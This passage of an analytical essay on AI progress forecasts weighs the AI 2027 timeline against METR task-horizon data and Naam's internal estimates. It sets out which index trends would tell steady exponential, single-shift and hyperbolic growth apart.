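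They reached this partly by keeping their old model and selecting the runs that matched METR's estimate. Every run already includes the model's assumption that automation will speed up progress further, so selecting among them cannot test it. Their simpler calculation is more informative because it extends the recent pace without further acceleration and still gives a date before the end of 2027. If that calculation is right, their date depends less on a faster-than-exponential curve than on how much ability they think a superhuman researcher needs.

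Naam disputes how capable AI is now as well as how fast it is improving. On the original *AI 2027* chart, AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting index scores into METR horizons gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI estimate.

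Much of that gap may come from whose working time is used to set a task's length. OpenAI's staff know their own code, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as such people. Dividing the 33-fold gap by those numbers leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times. It is harder to explain away Naam's finding that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. But researchers choose which tasks to give an AI, and if they choose harder ones as it improves, its success rate can stay low while its ability rises.

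### Which observations would separate the growth forms

The clearest test is to plot the doubling time against the date. The doubling time stays level under steady exponential growth, drops once and levels off after a single change of slope, and keeps falling towards zero under hyperbolic growth. METR's horizon won't be suitable for this test until METR has many more tasks that take people days or weeks, so for now the test has to rely on indices. The table gives rough expectations for Anthropic's index, using METR's central estimate.

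| Growth form | Anthropic's index in 2027 | Other evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | back to about 15 points a year | the best score across all companies keeps rising by 14 or 15 points a year |
| One change of slope | about 29 points a year throughout | gains stay largest where computers can check the answers |
| Hyperbolic | about 58 points a year by January, then steeper still | each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the one before |

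In six months, a rate of 58 points a year would add over 14 points more than a rate of 29. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for a single model can be about five points wide, so that difference would show up quickly. A slower hyperbola would be much harder to detect. If the rate has risen by a factor of only 1.1 so far, it would not double until the early 2030s, and a straight line would fit the 2027 data just as well.

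Progress outside programming and mathematics would help identify the cause. If AI is making research in general more productive, scores should also start to rise faster on tasks that computers cannot easily mark. Those scores should lag if the main cause is a training method that needs automatic marking.

Spending on AI research cannot keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely, and its eventual slowdown will allow another test. If the index slows in step with companies' spending, inputs were driving the trend. If the index keeps getting steeper after spending levels off, AI must be supplying much of the additional research effort.
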